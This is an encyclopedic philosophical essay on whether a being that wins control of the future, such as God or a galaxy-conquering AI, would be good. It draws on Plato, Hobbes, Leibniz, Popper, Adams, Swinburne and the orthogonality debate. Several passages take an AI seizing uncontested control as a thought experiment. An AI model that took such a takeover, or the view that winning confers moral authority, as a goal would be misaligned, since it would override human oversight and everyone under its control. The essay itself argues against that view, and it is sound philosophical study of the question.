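# Would a powerful future agent be good? The might-makes-right objection

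## What the claim and the objection say

A powerful future agent is any being or group able to determine how most of the future goes. Some philosophers, theologians and futurists expect such an agent to be good, and they have said so of God, humanity's remote descendants, alien civilisations and artificial minds. Critics raise the might-makes-right objection. They reply that power and morality are unrelated, and that anyone who expects the strongest agent to be good has either decided to call its will "good" or assumed a link between strength and goodness without showing one. The objection takes its name from the old slogan "might makes right", the view that what the strongest want or enforce is right because they are the strongest.

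Suppose one artificial mind, after a long contest with rival machines and civilisations, gains control of a whole galaxy, and nobody can stop or overrule it. A commentator says this is good news, because a mind that can outthink and outlast every rival must understand the world better than anyone before it, and a being that capable would be good. A sceptic asks what the commentator knows about this mind other than that it won.

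Eliezer Yudkowsky once reasoned as the commentator does. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalls believing in his youth that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". Someone put the sceptic's question to him and added that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He took this for denial, because moral thinking requires intelligence and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In the dilemma, two people each gain by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did.) By 2008 he was calling this his real wrong turn. The chimpanzee example shows that a creature needs some intelligence to think about morality, but not that a highly intelligent creature will think about it or act on its conclusions.

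### The dilemma

Suppose the commentator answers that "good" just means whatever the victor wants. Then the good news is only that the victor will get what it wants, which was already part of the story. The sentence "the victor is good" would be true whether the victor filled the galaxy with hospitals or torture chambers, so it gives nobody a reason to be glad.

Suppose instead that "good" means something independent of the victor's wishes. Then "the victor is powerful" and "the victor is good" are separate claims, and the commentator has evidence only for the first, so he needs a reason to expect power and goodness to occur together. Defenders of the claim have proposed several: that great power requires great knowledge, which improves conduct; that moral facts, if there are any, influence anyone who understands the world well enough; that competition eliminates cruel agents; and that powerful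 agents have to bargain with one another, and their bargains come to resemble morality.

A defender might try to avoid both horns of the dilemma by holding that goodness is what the strongest agent wants, while granting that the word "good" does not mean this. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that for any natural property one can sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good, and he concluded that "good" does not refer to a natural property. "The victor wants it, but is it good?" does look like a sensible question. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) points out that a competent speaker can also wonder whether water is H2O, and it is. Two concepts can refer to one property. The defender's claim is therefore not empty, but it needs support, as the chemists' claim about water did, so the defender still has to give a reason for it.

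### Three senses of "unrelated"

When critics call power and morality unrelated, they may mean that the two are different concepts, that neither causes the other, or that an agent's power is no evidence about whether it is good.

The fact that two concepts differ doesn't settle whether one property helps cause the other or is evidence of it. Being tall is different from being good at basketball, and a tall person can be hopeless at the game. But height helps a player shoot over defenders, and a coach who learns only that a stranger is over two metres tall can sensibly raise her estimate of how well he plays.

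One trait can be evidence of another without causing it. Large feet may not help a basketball player, but they tend to go with height, which does help, so very large feet are some evidence of skill. A defender of the claim could similarly argue that strength and kindness have a common cause. If patience, for example, made agents both stronger and kinder, strength would be evidence of kindness even though neither caused the other.

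Power and goodness are different things, but a sceptic is wrong to conclude from this that the victor's power is no evidence about whether it is good. People who believe that power corrupts cannot accept that conclusion, because if they are right, power is evidence against goodness.

Let P(G) be the probability that an agent is good, judged before learning anything about its power, and P(G | W) the probability after learning that it has won control of the future. Evidential unrelatedness means that P(G | W) = P(G), so any difference between the two refutes it. But the commentator's cheerfulness is justified only if P(G | W) is high, and a modest link between goodness and winning will not make it high. Suppose, for illustration, that one contender in a hundred is good, and that a good contender is three times as likely to win as one that is not good. Learning that an agent has won then raises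 the probability that it is good from 1 per cent to 3/102, or about 3 per cent.

A correlation in one population may also fail in another. Scouts have already picked professional basketball players for performance, and the shorter ones must have had other strengths to be chosen, so a few extra centimetres may not predict which professionals play better. Similarly, whatever link exists between cleverness or success and decency among human beings, who share a biology and grow up dependent on one another, might not hold for an agent with a wholly different origin.

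### What "might makes right" can mean

Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, gives the classic statement of the slogan: "Justice is nothing other than the advantage of the stronger." He explains that every regime makes laws in its own interest and then declares them just for its subjects. Readers have disagreed ever since about what he meant, and the main interpretations differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to the others.

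The slogan is hard to defend as a definition of "right" or "just". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* observes that a strong and rapacious tyrant acts to his own advantage, so by the definition he acts justly. But Thrasymachus himself describes the tyrant as perfectly unjust, and praises him for it.

It could instead be a view about what the strong are entitled to. In *Thrasymachus and the Order of Pleonexia* (pleonexia is Greek for greed, the drive to have more), Fissell takes Thrasymachus to believe that the strongest thrive, that the weak die off, and that this is how things should be. "Should" has its ordinary sense here, so the view is a moral principle, though a repellent one, and a person can understand it and still reject it.

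Thrasymachus can also be read as debunking moral talk rather than offering a theory of what is right. On this reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the powerful use talk of justice to manage the weak, and people who behave justly are dupes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)* likewise connects the slogan with the view that societies construct their moral values. This account of where moral beliefs come from does not help the commentator's case. If rulers shape the morality of the ruled, the galactic victor's subjects will call it good whatever it is like, so their praise is very weak evidence that it is good.

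Finally, people have treated victory as a sign of goodness. Medieval trial by combat rested on the presumption that God would not let the guilty man win, so victory indicated a man's innocence but did not create it. Cannon (2013), in *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, uses similar but secular-sounding reasoning within a religious argument. He argues that posthumans with the power to create worlds are probably more benevolent than humanity, because otherwise they would not have survived their own technology long enough to gain and keep that power. This is a claim about probabilities, so it allows exceptions. "Might makes right" is a poor label for such reasoning, because it uses "benevolence" in the usual sense and can be tested by asking whether malevolent civilisations really do tend to destroy themselves.

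Several of these readings have versions about future might. Karl Popper attacked the view that coming might, rather than present might, makes right. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) suggests that the norms of a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, might be part of what morality is or a guide to it. The blogger Scott Alexander has imagined powerful minds forming a "superentity" by bargaining.

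### What "the agent would be good" can mean

The senses of "good" also need to be distinguished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes what is good for someone, what is good of its kind (as a good knife is), and what is good without qualification.

The commentator may mean that the victor would be good for us, in the sense that human beings would fare well under it. Popular versions of the claim often start with this idea. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, reports that Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, thinks people will get to a better place only if AI replaces the "evil people at the top". His remark combines two claims, that people would be better off and that the new leaders would be morally better than the old. Either could be true without the other, since a cruel person may still treat a pet kindly.

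An agent can also be good by its own standards, in that it achieves its aims. This is close to the sense in which Jack may be a good thief. The word "thief" sets the standard, and meeting it doesn't show whether Jack is a good man. A victor whose only aim was to grind every planet into a perfect sphere would be good in this sense if it did so. Winning control of the future is excellent evidence of this kind of goodness, and it is tempting to infer that the victor is also good in one of the other senses.

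Moral goodness concerns how the agent treats others and why, such as whether it keeps its promises or gives weight to the interests of those who cannot resist it. Cosmic goodness is the goodness of the universe or its history as such, which philosophers also call goodness simpliciter. Some understand it as goodness from the point of view of the universe, and others as the sum of what is good for everyone in it. Philosophers still dispute whether the idea makes sense at all, and Abma writes in *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* that the conceptual arguments have not yet settled the question.

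Something can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. If the victor promises humanity safety, then painlessly kills everyone and replaces them with a much larger population of happier creatures, this is bad for us and, on most views, a grave moral wrong. But it may be an improvement if the goodness of the universe is the sum of its inhabitants' welfare, and the victor, who planned it all along, has succeeded by its own standards. A defender who gives reasons to expect one of these kinds of goodness therefore can't simply conclude that another will follow.

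### Moral facts and moral motives

Whether goodness is independent of the victor's will is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist will say that if torturing people for fun is wrong, it would still be wrong if every living thing came to enjoy watching it. Naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about whether such truths are part of the natural world. Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely, for the view that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* suggests calling this minimal realism, and reserving "robust realism" for the view that moral facts are also objective. If "right" meant "what the strongest agent wants", moral claims would report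 facts about that agent's wants, and some would be true. The view that might makes right would then count as a minimal realism, so only robust realism rules it out.

Moral anti-realism is the view that moral truths either don't exist or depend on the attitudes of some agent or group. Error theorists hold that people use moral claims to state facts, but that none of these claims is true. Non-cognitivists hold that people use moral claims to express attitudes such as approval, not to state facts. Other anti-realists accept that there are moral truths but hold that they depend on what some person or community cares about.

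Anti-realism does not imply that might makes right. An error theorist holds that "the victor is good" and "the victor is evil" are both untrue. For a non-cognitivist, a commentator who calls the victor good is expressing approval, which the sceptic is free to withhold. If moral truths depend on attitudes, the victor's goodness depends on whose attitudes count. If ours do, the victor is good only if it acts as our values require, and its strength does not settle whether it does. Might makes right follows only if we choose the victor's own attitudes as the standard because it won.

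Realism does not make the victor good either, since a being might know every moral truth and ignore them all. Motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act right thereby feels at least some pull to do it, is meant to close this gap. Externalism holds that the pull depends instead on a further desire, such as the desire to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the most ambitious version of internalism with J. L. Mackie's account of Plato, in which the philosopher-kings of the *Republic* can safely hold unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good overrules any contrary inclination.

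The commentator needs moral motivation to override everything else, but contemporary philosophers reject the idea that it ordinarily does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Present-day internalists allow that a stronger desire can outweigh it, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. They disagree with externalists about the amoralist, a person who appears to make moral judgments and does not care. Internalists usually reply that such a person is not really making moral judgments, and perhaps uses "wrong" only for what other people call wrong. Externalists think he is making them and remains indifferent. This dispute would matter little to people ruled by a powerful amoralist, who would be indifferent to morality on either view. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung accordingly rejects using realism and internalism together against the orthogonality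 thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

### Some quick answers

Both sides have short answers that would settle the dispute if they worked. The commentator can say that intelligent beings are good. The forum post *The Superwisdom Thesis* does this by including moral discernment in its definition of intelligence. He can also say that people become morally better over the course of history, so whoever holds power late in it will be better than those who held it early, or that cooperation is an advantage, so only agents who deal fairly with others grow strong enough to win. The sceptic can say that a galaxy of torture chambers would obviously be bad, however strong its builder, and that nobody needs a theory of goodness to see this.

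## Can the strongest agent's will define what is good?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for letting a hired labourer die and is sure that piety requires it. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro says it is what the gods love. The Greek gods often disagree, so he has to change this to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

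Euthyphro answers that the gods love pious acts because they are pious, which defeats his definition of piety as what the gods love. If an act's piety explains why the gods love it, piety cannot consist in being loved by them. An expert jeweller may approve of all and only the real gold in a shop, but her approval does not make it gold. Euthyphro could have kept his definition by answering that acts are pious because the gods love them, but he would then have had to admit that murder would be pious if the gods happened to love it.

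Does a supreme will want things because they are good, or are they good because it wants them? The question applies to God, to the machine that won the galaxy, and to the cosmic host whose norms Bostrom thinks may be part of what morality is. The first answer implies a standard that the machine might fail to meet. The second is voluntarism, the view that things are good or right because some will chooses them. If the will counts because it is the strongest, voluntarism becomes might makes right, and the victor is guaranteed to be good. The question would also apply to several supreme wills in full agreement, since Socrates asked it after Euthyphro had said that all the gods agree.

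### Hobbes on irresistible power

In "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that God's right to rule human beings and make them suffer comes from God's "irresistible power" alone. He rejects the view that it comes from the gratitude they owe God for creating them.

Hobbes starts from life without government, where he holds that everyone has a natural right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. Nobody is strong enough to enforce such a right, so people gave it up for their own safety and agreed to set up a sovereign. But a man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes concludes that dominion belongs naturally to any being whose power nobody can resist. He applies this to God, but the same reasoning would give an irresistible machine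 the right to rule.

Hobbes finds support in the Book of Job. Job's friends conclude from his suffering that he has sinned, while Job insists that he is innocent. God agrees that Job is innocent but defends the suffering by pointing to his own power, asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes takes this to show that God may justly afflict people who have done nothing wrong, as he afflicts animals, which cannot sin. If Hobbes is right, suffering does not prove guilt, and it would be odd to treat victory as proof of goodness.

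Hobbes's argument assumes a natural right rather than deriving one from strength. He says he need only show in what case the right "is never taken away", and irresistible power explains why its holder keeps a right that everyone supposedly had at the start. A critic who thinks that no one ever had a right to torture his neighbour will reject the premise that everyone has a natural right to everything. Hobbes also assumes that people's own safety is their only reason for giving the right up. If the neighbour's pain is a reason too, the man with irresistible power had a reason to restrain himself all along.

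Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a limited right. Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains the right of nature as a liberty, and a person at liberty to do something has no obligation not to do it. The victor might in this sense be at liberty to afflict us, but its afflictions could still be horrible.

Hobbes says that when we call God "good" or "just", we mean to show how much we admire him and "how ready we would be to obey Him", not to declare what he is. He adds that the sovereign may decide by law which words count as honouring God in public worship, and that private subjects ought to use them. If the galactic victor's subjects call it good in this sense, their praise shows only that they are ready to obey it. But Hobbes does not use "good" this way throughout the chapter. He also writes that love relates to another's goodness, while hope and fear relate to power, which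 makes sense only if goodness and power are different things.

### Leibniz's reply

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Hobbes in his unfinished *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (c. 1702–3). He grants that whatever God wills is good and just, then asks, as Socrates did, whether it is good and just because God wills it. If it is, Leibniz thinks, nobody has any reason to praise God for being just. He had already used this argument against Descartes in the *Discourse on Metaphysics*. If God's will makes things good, Leibniz complains there, "justice is tyrannically defined as what best pleases the most powerful", and God would have been equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite of what he did.

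People praise a judge for acquitting an innocent defendant because she would have deserved blame for convicting him. If any verdict she gave were just, calling her a just judge would mean only that she is a judge.

Hobbes thinks that praise of God expresses honour and does not describe God, so he can accept that it does not distinguish one possible God from another. This position is consistent, but the commentator who welcomes the galactic victor cannot adopt it, because he claims to describe the victor.

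Leibniz also imagines that an intelligent, invisible and very evil power has become master of the world. If power makes its holder just, this devil is just. Leibniz says that it would still be evil, even if people had to honour it out of fear. A determined voluntarist can reply that the devil would be just, and that anyone who recoils is applying the standards of the present God to a world where they no longer hold. So the example will convince only people who are more certain that the devil is evil than that power makes right. Nearly everyone is, so the voluntarist needs a strong argument to change their minds.

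Power also comes in degrees. Leibniz points out that if power made people just, they would be just in proportion to their power, and experience shows that they are not. The voluntarist can reply that only supreme power counts, but must then explain why the second strongest agent in the galaxy, which may be only slightly weaker than the strongest, has no moral authority at all until its rival fails.

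Leibniz's last argument is less successful. He says in the *Discourse* that every act of will presupposes a reason, so God's reasons come before his choices and cannot depend on them. This is true of many choices, but a reason can be only a fact about the chooser's tastes, as when someone orders tea because she likes tea. The victor's reasons could all be of that kind.

Leibniz defined justice without reference to power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics*, he called it the "charity of the wise man", and understood love as pleasure in the happiness and perfection of others. He similarly separates God's power from his goodness in *Making the Case for God*, where power and wisdom belong to God's greatness, which we should honour, while his goodness is something we should love.

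### Successive winners

Suppose that A rules the galaxy for a thousand years and forbids slavery. B then conquers A and requires slavery. If right is whatever the strongest agent wills, was slavery wrong while A ruled?

The simplest answer is that slavery was wrong while A ruled and became right when B won. That would be unremarkable if "right" only meant "lawful", since laws change like this all the time. But suppose a woman refuses to own slaves in the last year of A's reign and the first year of B's. Her reasons are the same in both years, and she avoids causing the same suffering. According to the theory, she has gone from acting rightly to acting wrongly because of a battle she may not have heard about. If C later defeats B and bans slavery again, she is once more in the right. And under the theory we can't call C's victory an improvement, because B's arrangements were perfect by the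 only standard in force while B ruled.

Defining good as the strongest agent's will also gives people no guidance on which side to help while A and B are evenly matched, because neither is supreme. B's invasion is hard to judge too, because A's will condemned it, B's will approved it, and the invasion itself transferred authority from A to B.

A voluntarist could accept all this and say, without contradiction, that right varies with the ruler. But he would have to call A, B and C good in turn, so his praise of a future ruler would again give nobody a reason to be glad.

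He might instead say that the latest winner settles what is right at *every* date. Then B's conquest means that slavery had been right throughout A's thousand years, and that everyone who refused to own slaves had acted wrongly with no way of knowing it. When C reverses B, it turns out that they had acted rightly after all, and that B's slaveholders had wronged their slaves by obeying the only supreme power there was. Yet nothing about A's reign or B's has changed. The voluntarist can stop these reversals by saying that only the final winner counts, the ruler whom nobody ever overthrows.

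### Popper on coming might

Karl Popper attacked a view of this kind, the moral theory that goes with historicism, in chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* defines historicism as the view that laws govern history and give it a necessary direction and end-point. Popper mainly had Marxism in mind. A Marxist who is certain that the workers will win may conclude that their side is right because it will win.

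Popper calls the older form of the idea moral positivism, the theory that there is "no moral standard but the one which exists". Nobody can then criticise the existing order on moral grounds, because that order sets the standard. He calls the version in which "coming might is right" moral futurism, and thinks it differs only in replacing the present with the future. Under moral futurism, nobody can criticise the coming order on moral grounds, whether the future begins tomorrow or in five hundred years. A futurist may call a conservative a coward for siding with the powers that be, but the conservative can make the same charge against the futurist for siding with future powers.

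He adds that futurists forget that "the present is the future of the past". When A ruled, B was the coming might, and a futurist who knew this ought to have sided with B. Once B is in power and C is approaching, the same futurist ought to turn against B, though his only new objection is that B is going to lose.

Popper names Hegel as the leading moral positivist, but this history is open to dispute. Kaufmann (1959) treats Popper's chapter on Hegel as the fullest statement of a legend that needs debunking. The objection to moral positivism stands whether or not Hegel held it. Popper also says that Marx was better than the theory. He thinks Marx's condemnation of capitalism was fundamentally moral, and that Marx hated the system because it resembled slavery. A person can hate slavery for what it does to slaves without knowing whether it will last.

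The main weakness of moral futurism is that knowing what will happen does not settle what anyone should do about it. Suppose A's subjects learn for certain that B will conquer them and bring slavery back. They can still help people escape beyond B's reach, delay the conquest by a generation, or refuse to serve as overseers afterwards. Whether they should is a further question. A doctor who knows her patient will die does not therefore have a duty to hasten the death. Popper held that whether to accept the morality of the future just because it is the future's is itself a moral problem. He also separated facts from decisions in discussing equality before the law, which he called a political demand that rests on a moral decision and is independent of any theory about whether people are born equal.

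Resisting a power that is bound to win is sometimes pointless, and then people have good reason not to throw their lives away. That reason comes from the value of their lives, not from B's future success, and it gives nobody a reason to *help* B.

Whether a forecast of victory comes true can also depend on the decisions it is meant to guide. Popper notes that believing in progress can help bring it about. If A's subjects stop fighting because they have heard that B is certain to win, B may win for that reason. Someone still deciding whether to fight therefore cannot treat the result as settled.

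In a late essay reprinted in *The Great Ideas* (2022), Popper says that the claim to have proved scientifically that socialism is inevitable contains "a frightening moral danger". He also faults Marx for assuming that the workers would stay united after their victory. Marx did not foresee that a new ruling class, with its own bureaucracy and police, would split off from everyone else. People who join a side because it is forecast to win may therefore put somebody quite different in power. *The Open Society* describes how forecasting distorted the conduct of Communist parties even before any victory. They had learned from Marx that the workers' misery must grow until it caused a revolution, so they campaigned for better conditions to gain the workers' trust while having to hope that conditions would get worse.

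Popper had a separate argument that nobody can predict the course of history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that human knowledge affects events, and we cannot know today what we will only discover later, so we cannot foresee the events those discoveries will influence. This probably proves less than he hoped, because someone might predict which kind of agent will win without knowing what it will invent, just as a spectator can predict that a chess master will beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves. The moral objection does not depend on this argument, since A's subjects still had a decision to make even with perfect foresight.

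Appealing to the final winner stops the reversals between A, B and C, but it adds no independent standard, so the original difficulty remains. If the last ruler requires slavery, then on this view slavery has always been right. There may not even be a last ruler, since one conqueror could follow another for as long as there is anything to conquer. Hobbes's account of law doesn't support the appeal either, because he insists that commands become laws only once the sovereign has clearly made them known, and a ruler who will not exist for a million years has made nothing known to us.

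People drawn to using the final winner as the standard for what is good often seem to expect it to win by being wiser or kinder than its rivals. If that is the winner's appeal, then the standard is wisdom or kindness, and winning is only evidence that the winner meets it.

### Only a loving will

Robert Adams, an American philosopher, tried to hold that acts are wrong because God forbids them without accepting that cruelty would be a duty if God commanded it. *A Modified Divine Command Theory of Ethical Wrongness* (1973) proposes that believers who call an act wrong mean that it is contrary to God's commands, while assuming that God loves his creatures. If God commanded cruelty for its own sake, that assumption would be false, the believer's concept of wrongness would break down, and Adams would not say that it was wrong to disobey. By 1979 he had given up the claim about what believers mean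 and held instead that wrongness *is* the property of being contrary to a loving God's commands, much as water is H2O, whatever speakers have in mind.

A condition of this kind gives a sensible result when applied to the successive rulers. B's command to keep slaves creates no duty unless B loves the people it enslaves, and presumably it does not. This verdict depends on whether B is loving, not on how strong B is. Likewise, C would not gain moral authority by beating B unless C were also loving.

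So the repair introduces a standard that is independent at least of the galactic victor. Adams would not have minded, since he never meant to ground morality in power, and he allowed that believers value kindness for reasons besides God's command. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he argues that things are good to the extent that they resemble God. What is good therefore depends on God's nature, which God does not choose, while God's commands determine what people are obliged to do.

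We can ask Socrates's question again about God's nature. Is it good to be loving because God is loving, or is God good because he is loving? William Alston, another defender of divine commands, compared God to the metal bar that used to define the metre. Other things were a metre long if they matched the bar, and it made no sense to ask what the bar itself had to match. Explanations of goodness may have to stop somewhere, and a theist may think that God is the right place. But a machine that has conquered the galaxy is still something to be judged by a standard of goodness, not the standard itself, and its victories don't show how loving it is.

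Love may also not be enough. Popper reports that Aristotle believed some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is both fitting and just for them. A ruler who loved its subjects and shared this belief would enslave them for their own good. A ruler that loves two people may also have to choose between them. Popper gives the example of Tom, who likes the theatre, and Dick, who likes dancing. Each lovingly insists on doing what the other prefers, and the more they love each other, the worse the conflict becomes. Popper concludes that they need impartiality and reasonable compromise to settle it. A ruler over billions of people with conflicting interests would need impartiality and compromise far more, so the repair would have to require that the supreme will be loving, fair and well informed. Each added requirement describes a good ruler more fully, but makes it less plausible that the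 ruler is good because it rules.

### Only an idealised will

Some philosophers identify what is good with what an agent would want under improved conditions. The voluntarist could likewise define the good as what the victor would want if it knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had thought for long enough, regardless of what it actually wants.

Whether it helps to appeal to an idealized version of the agent's will depends on how the agent is improved. Correcting only its facts and logic brings in no moral standard, but it doesn't rule out a cruel result either. An agent whose only aim is to grind planets into spheres might still want to do so after perfect reflection, and would just do it more efficiently. Adding impartiality or compassion makes the results more attractive, but whoever adds these conditions must be able to defend them. Roderick Firth's account of an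 ideal observer (1952), for example, requires the observer to be disinterested as well as fully informed. A ruler that favours its own kind could ask why it should care about a disinterested observer's reactions. Answering that partiality is a moral fault would assume the standard that the account was supposed to supply.

A defender of idealisation can fairly reply that partiality distorts judgment in many subjects, which is why people do not appoint referees who have bet on the match. He may therefore be able to justify requiring impartiality as a condition of reliable judgment in general, without appealing to morality. But a referee's partiality is a defect because it can lead him to get facts wrong, such as whether the ball crossed the line. If there are similar facts about goodness, independent of the observer, the observer's will does not create them. If there are no such facts, it is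 unclear what an impartial judgment would be more reliable about.

There is also no obvious reason why the idealised will should be the victor's. We could idealise the wishes of one of B's slaves in the same way. If B and the slave would want the same things after perfect reflection, the slave's idealised will is as good a standard as B's, and the conquest is irrelevant. If they would want different things, the voluntarist needs a reason to prefer B's will. B's better information can't be that reason, because idealisation gives the slave the same information, so the only reason left is that B won.

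### The authority of an independent standard

The voluntarist's best reply is to ask what authority a standard of goodness could have over us if it did not depend on anyone's will. A law has a legislator, and Hobbes begins his chapter on God's kingdom with the idea that we can know what the law is only if we know who is sovereign. A standard that nobody laid down and nobody enforces may look like a law without a lawgiver. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe made the related argument that the modern idea of moral obligation is left over from a time when people believed in a divine legislator, as if the word "criminal" had survived after everyone had forgotten about criminal courts. She did not, however, want to put power in the lawgiver's place.

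Voluntarists have also thought that an independent standard demeans God, because he would have to obey something above him. Leibniz did not see it as a restriction. In his *Reflexions On Mr. Hobbes Work* he describes an obligation that reason imposes and that the wise always carry out, and he calls this kind of necessity "happy and desirable". Similarly, a mathematician is not restricted by being unable to believe that seven is even.

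The demand for a source of authority is reasonable, but the voluntarist has to meet it too, by explaining why anyone should obey the strongest agent. If the answer is that it will punish those who refuse, people have a self-interested reason to obey, like their reason to hand a mugger their wallets. They might still act rightly by cheating the mugger when he isn't looking. If the answer is that subjects *ought* to obey their sovereign, then at least one obligation does not come from the sovereign's will. A further command could not create it, because that command would bind only people who were already obliged to obey. The seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth used this argument against Hobbes and against theologians who traced all morality to God's will.

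So each side has to stop explaining somewhere, the voluntarist at a will and his opponent at a standard. Leibniz defended stopping at a standard by comparing the principles of justice to the truths of mathematics and logic, which hold without anyone having enacted them. According to the editorial summary of the *Meditation*, his argument never becomes quite as strong as it seems it will. The comparison does show that some truths need no legislator. But an engineer who ignores arithmetic will build bridges that collapse, whereas a sufficiently powerful agent that ignores justice may suffer nothing. A defender of independent standards still has to explain how justice can give such an agent a reason to act.

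Even if nobody can supply that account, the strongest agent's will does not define what is good, because anti-realism does not by itself give B's wishes more authority than its slaves' wishes.

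## Would a being that knows more act better?

If goodness does not depend on the victor's will, the commentator can still hope the victor will find out what goodness requires and act on it. Ignorance has often led people to act badly. For example, people burned women as witches partly because they believed witches caused disease and crop failures. A mind that understood disease and crops would not make that mistake, and perhaps a mind that understood everything would make no moral mistakes.

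The argument has five steps:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would learn them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. Nothing else would move it more strongly in another direction.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent being would act well.

The commentator must also assume that taking over the galaxy requires this much intelligence. That is plausible for a long contest between clever machines, but a plague can overrun a planet with no intelligence.

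Moral realism is only the first step in arguing that a being that knows more would act better. A realist can consistently believe that no mind could ever know certain moral truths, just as no mind may be able to know how many sparrows were alive on the day Caesar died. She can also accept that a being might know the moral truth and ignore it, or care about it less than about grinding planets into spheres.

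Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he lists them as three claims: that moral realism is true, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and that a form of internalism holds which is strong enough to make any such agent act on it. He is sceptical, and remarks on how benign the universe would be if all three held, since its laws would both permit intelligence and guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good.

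A 2025 forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, defends a weaker version. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing an act is wrong is a strong motive not to do it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. One commenter replied that these are only "directional effects", which may be weak and which other factors may oppose. A general tendency to have true beliefs may also not extend to morality, just as university graduates know more than other people on average but may know less about farming.

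### Swinburne's perfectly free God

Richard Swinburne, an Oxford philosopher of religion, has given the fullest version of the argument, though his is about God rather than the victor. In chapter 11 of *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), he tries to show only that the idea of a perfectly good person makes sense. As Secular Frontier's *The Perfect Goodness of God* (2013) reconstructs it, he argues that the idea of a perfectly free and omniscient person makes sense, and that any such person would have to be perfectly good. A coherent statement cannot entail an incoherent one, so the idea of a perfectly good person must make sense too.

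In *God's Moral Goodness* (2022), Swinburne argues, this time from omnipotence, that such a person would have to be good. Human beings often do what they believe is wrong because they have inclinations they did not choose, such as laziness or spite. Swinburne thinks a truly omnipotent being would have no such inclinations, so only its knowledge of the available actions could influence its choices. It would know which actions were good and which were better than others. He also holds that anyone who believes an action is good has some motivation to do it, and has more motivation to do an action they believe is better. He concludes that God, having no contrary inclinations, always does the best action if there is one.

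Sometimes there is no best action. If stars are good and more stars are better, God could always have improved the universe by adding another star. Swinburne says that in such cases God will do some good action and never a bad one. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, had asked how the argument gets from God doing good actions to God doing the *best* one. The claim that agents are more motivated to do what they believe is better fills this gap, if it is true. A woman might think famine relief is a better cause than the opera but feel equally drawn to both, though Swinburne could attribute this to a love of opera she didn't choose.

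God's freedom from unchosen inclinations, rather than his intelligence, ensures that nothing outweighs his moral beliefs. The victor of the galactic contest has power over others, which is different from this freedom. A Roman emperor could have almost anyone killed and still be unable to control his temper. An agent that evolved, or that engineers built, starts out with drives it did not choose, and winning does not remove them.

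A defender might reply that a superintelligence could edit its own motives and would delete the irrational ones. But it would have to use its existing motives to decide what to delete. If it cares most about making spheres, it will probably delete whatever distracts it from that, including any pity it feels.

Swinburne's account of motivation also makes it hard to explain how a being could become moral by learning more. He says that nobody would have the concept of moral goodness unless believing an action good inclined them to do it. If so, a being that is not disposed to care about goodness cannot acquire the concept and then start caring as a result. Swinburne can say that God, being omniscient, must have the concept and the motivation that comes with it, but the victor is not omniscient and might lack both.

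Swinburne prefers this kind of God partly because he thinks simple hypotheses are more probable, and a being with unlimited power is simpler than one with particular limits and tastes. Mark Wynn, who restates the derivation in *Some Reflections on Richard S. Swinburne's "God's Moral Goodness"*, suggested that God might have preferences of his own, for instance for creating human beings rather than some equally valuable creature. Swinburne answered that this would make God's nature arbitrary and therefore less probable. Even if this reasoning works for a creator with no history, it does not apply to a conqueror. Historians would not accept that Genghis Khan probably had no personal tastes just because that is the simplest hypothesis.

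### The evil-god challenge

In *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010), Stephen Law asks why belief in a good God is more reasonable than belief in a god who is just as powerful and knowledgeable but perfectly evil. The existence and order of the universe may suggest a creator, but they do not show whether that creator is good or evil. Most people would say the world contains far too much love and laughter for an evil god to have made it. Law replies that the same reasoning counts against a good god, because the world also seems to contain far too much suffering.

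Law shows that many theistic explanations of suffering work equally well in reverse. If a good God permits cruelty because he values free choice, an evil god could permit kindness because only free people can be truly to blame for their cruelty. He might let parents love their children so that bereavement will hurt them more. Most people find these stories absurd, and Law asks why the theistic explanations are any better.

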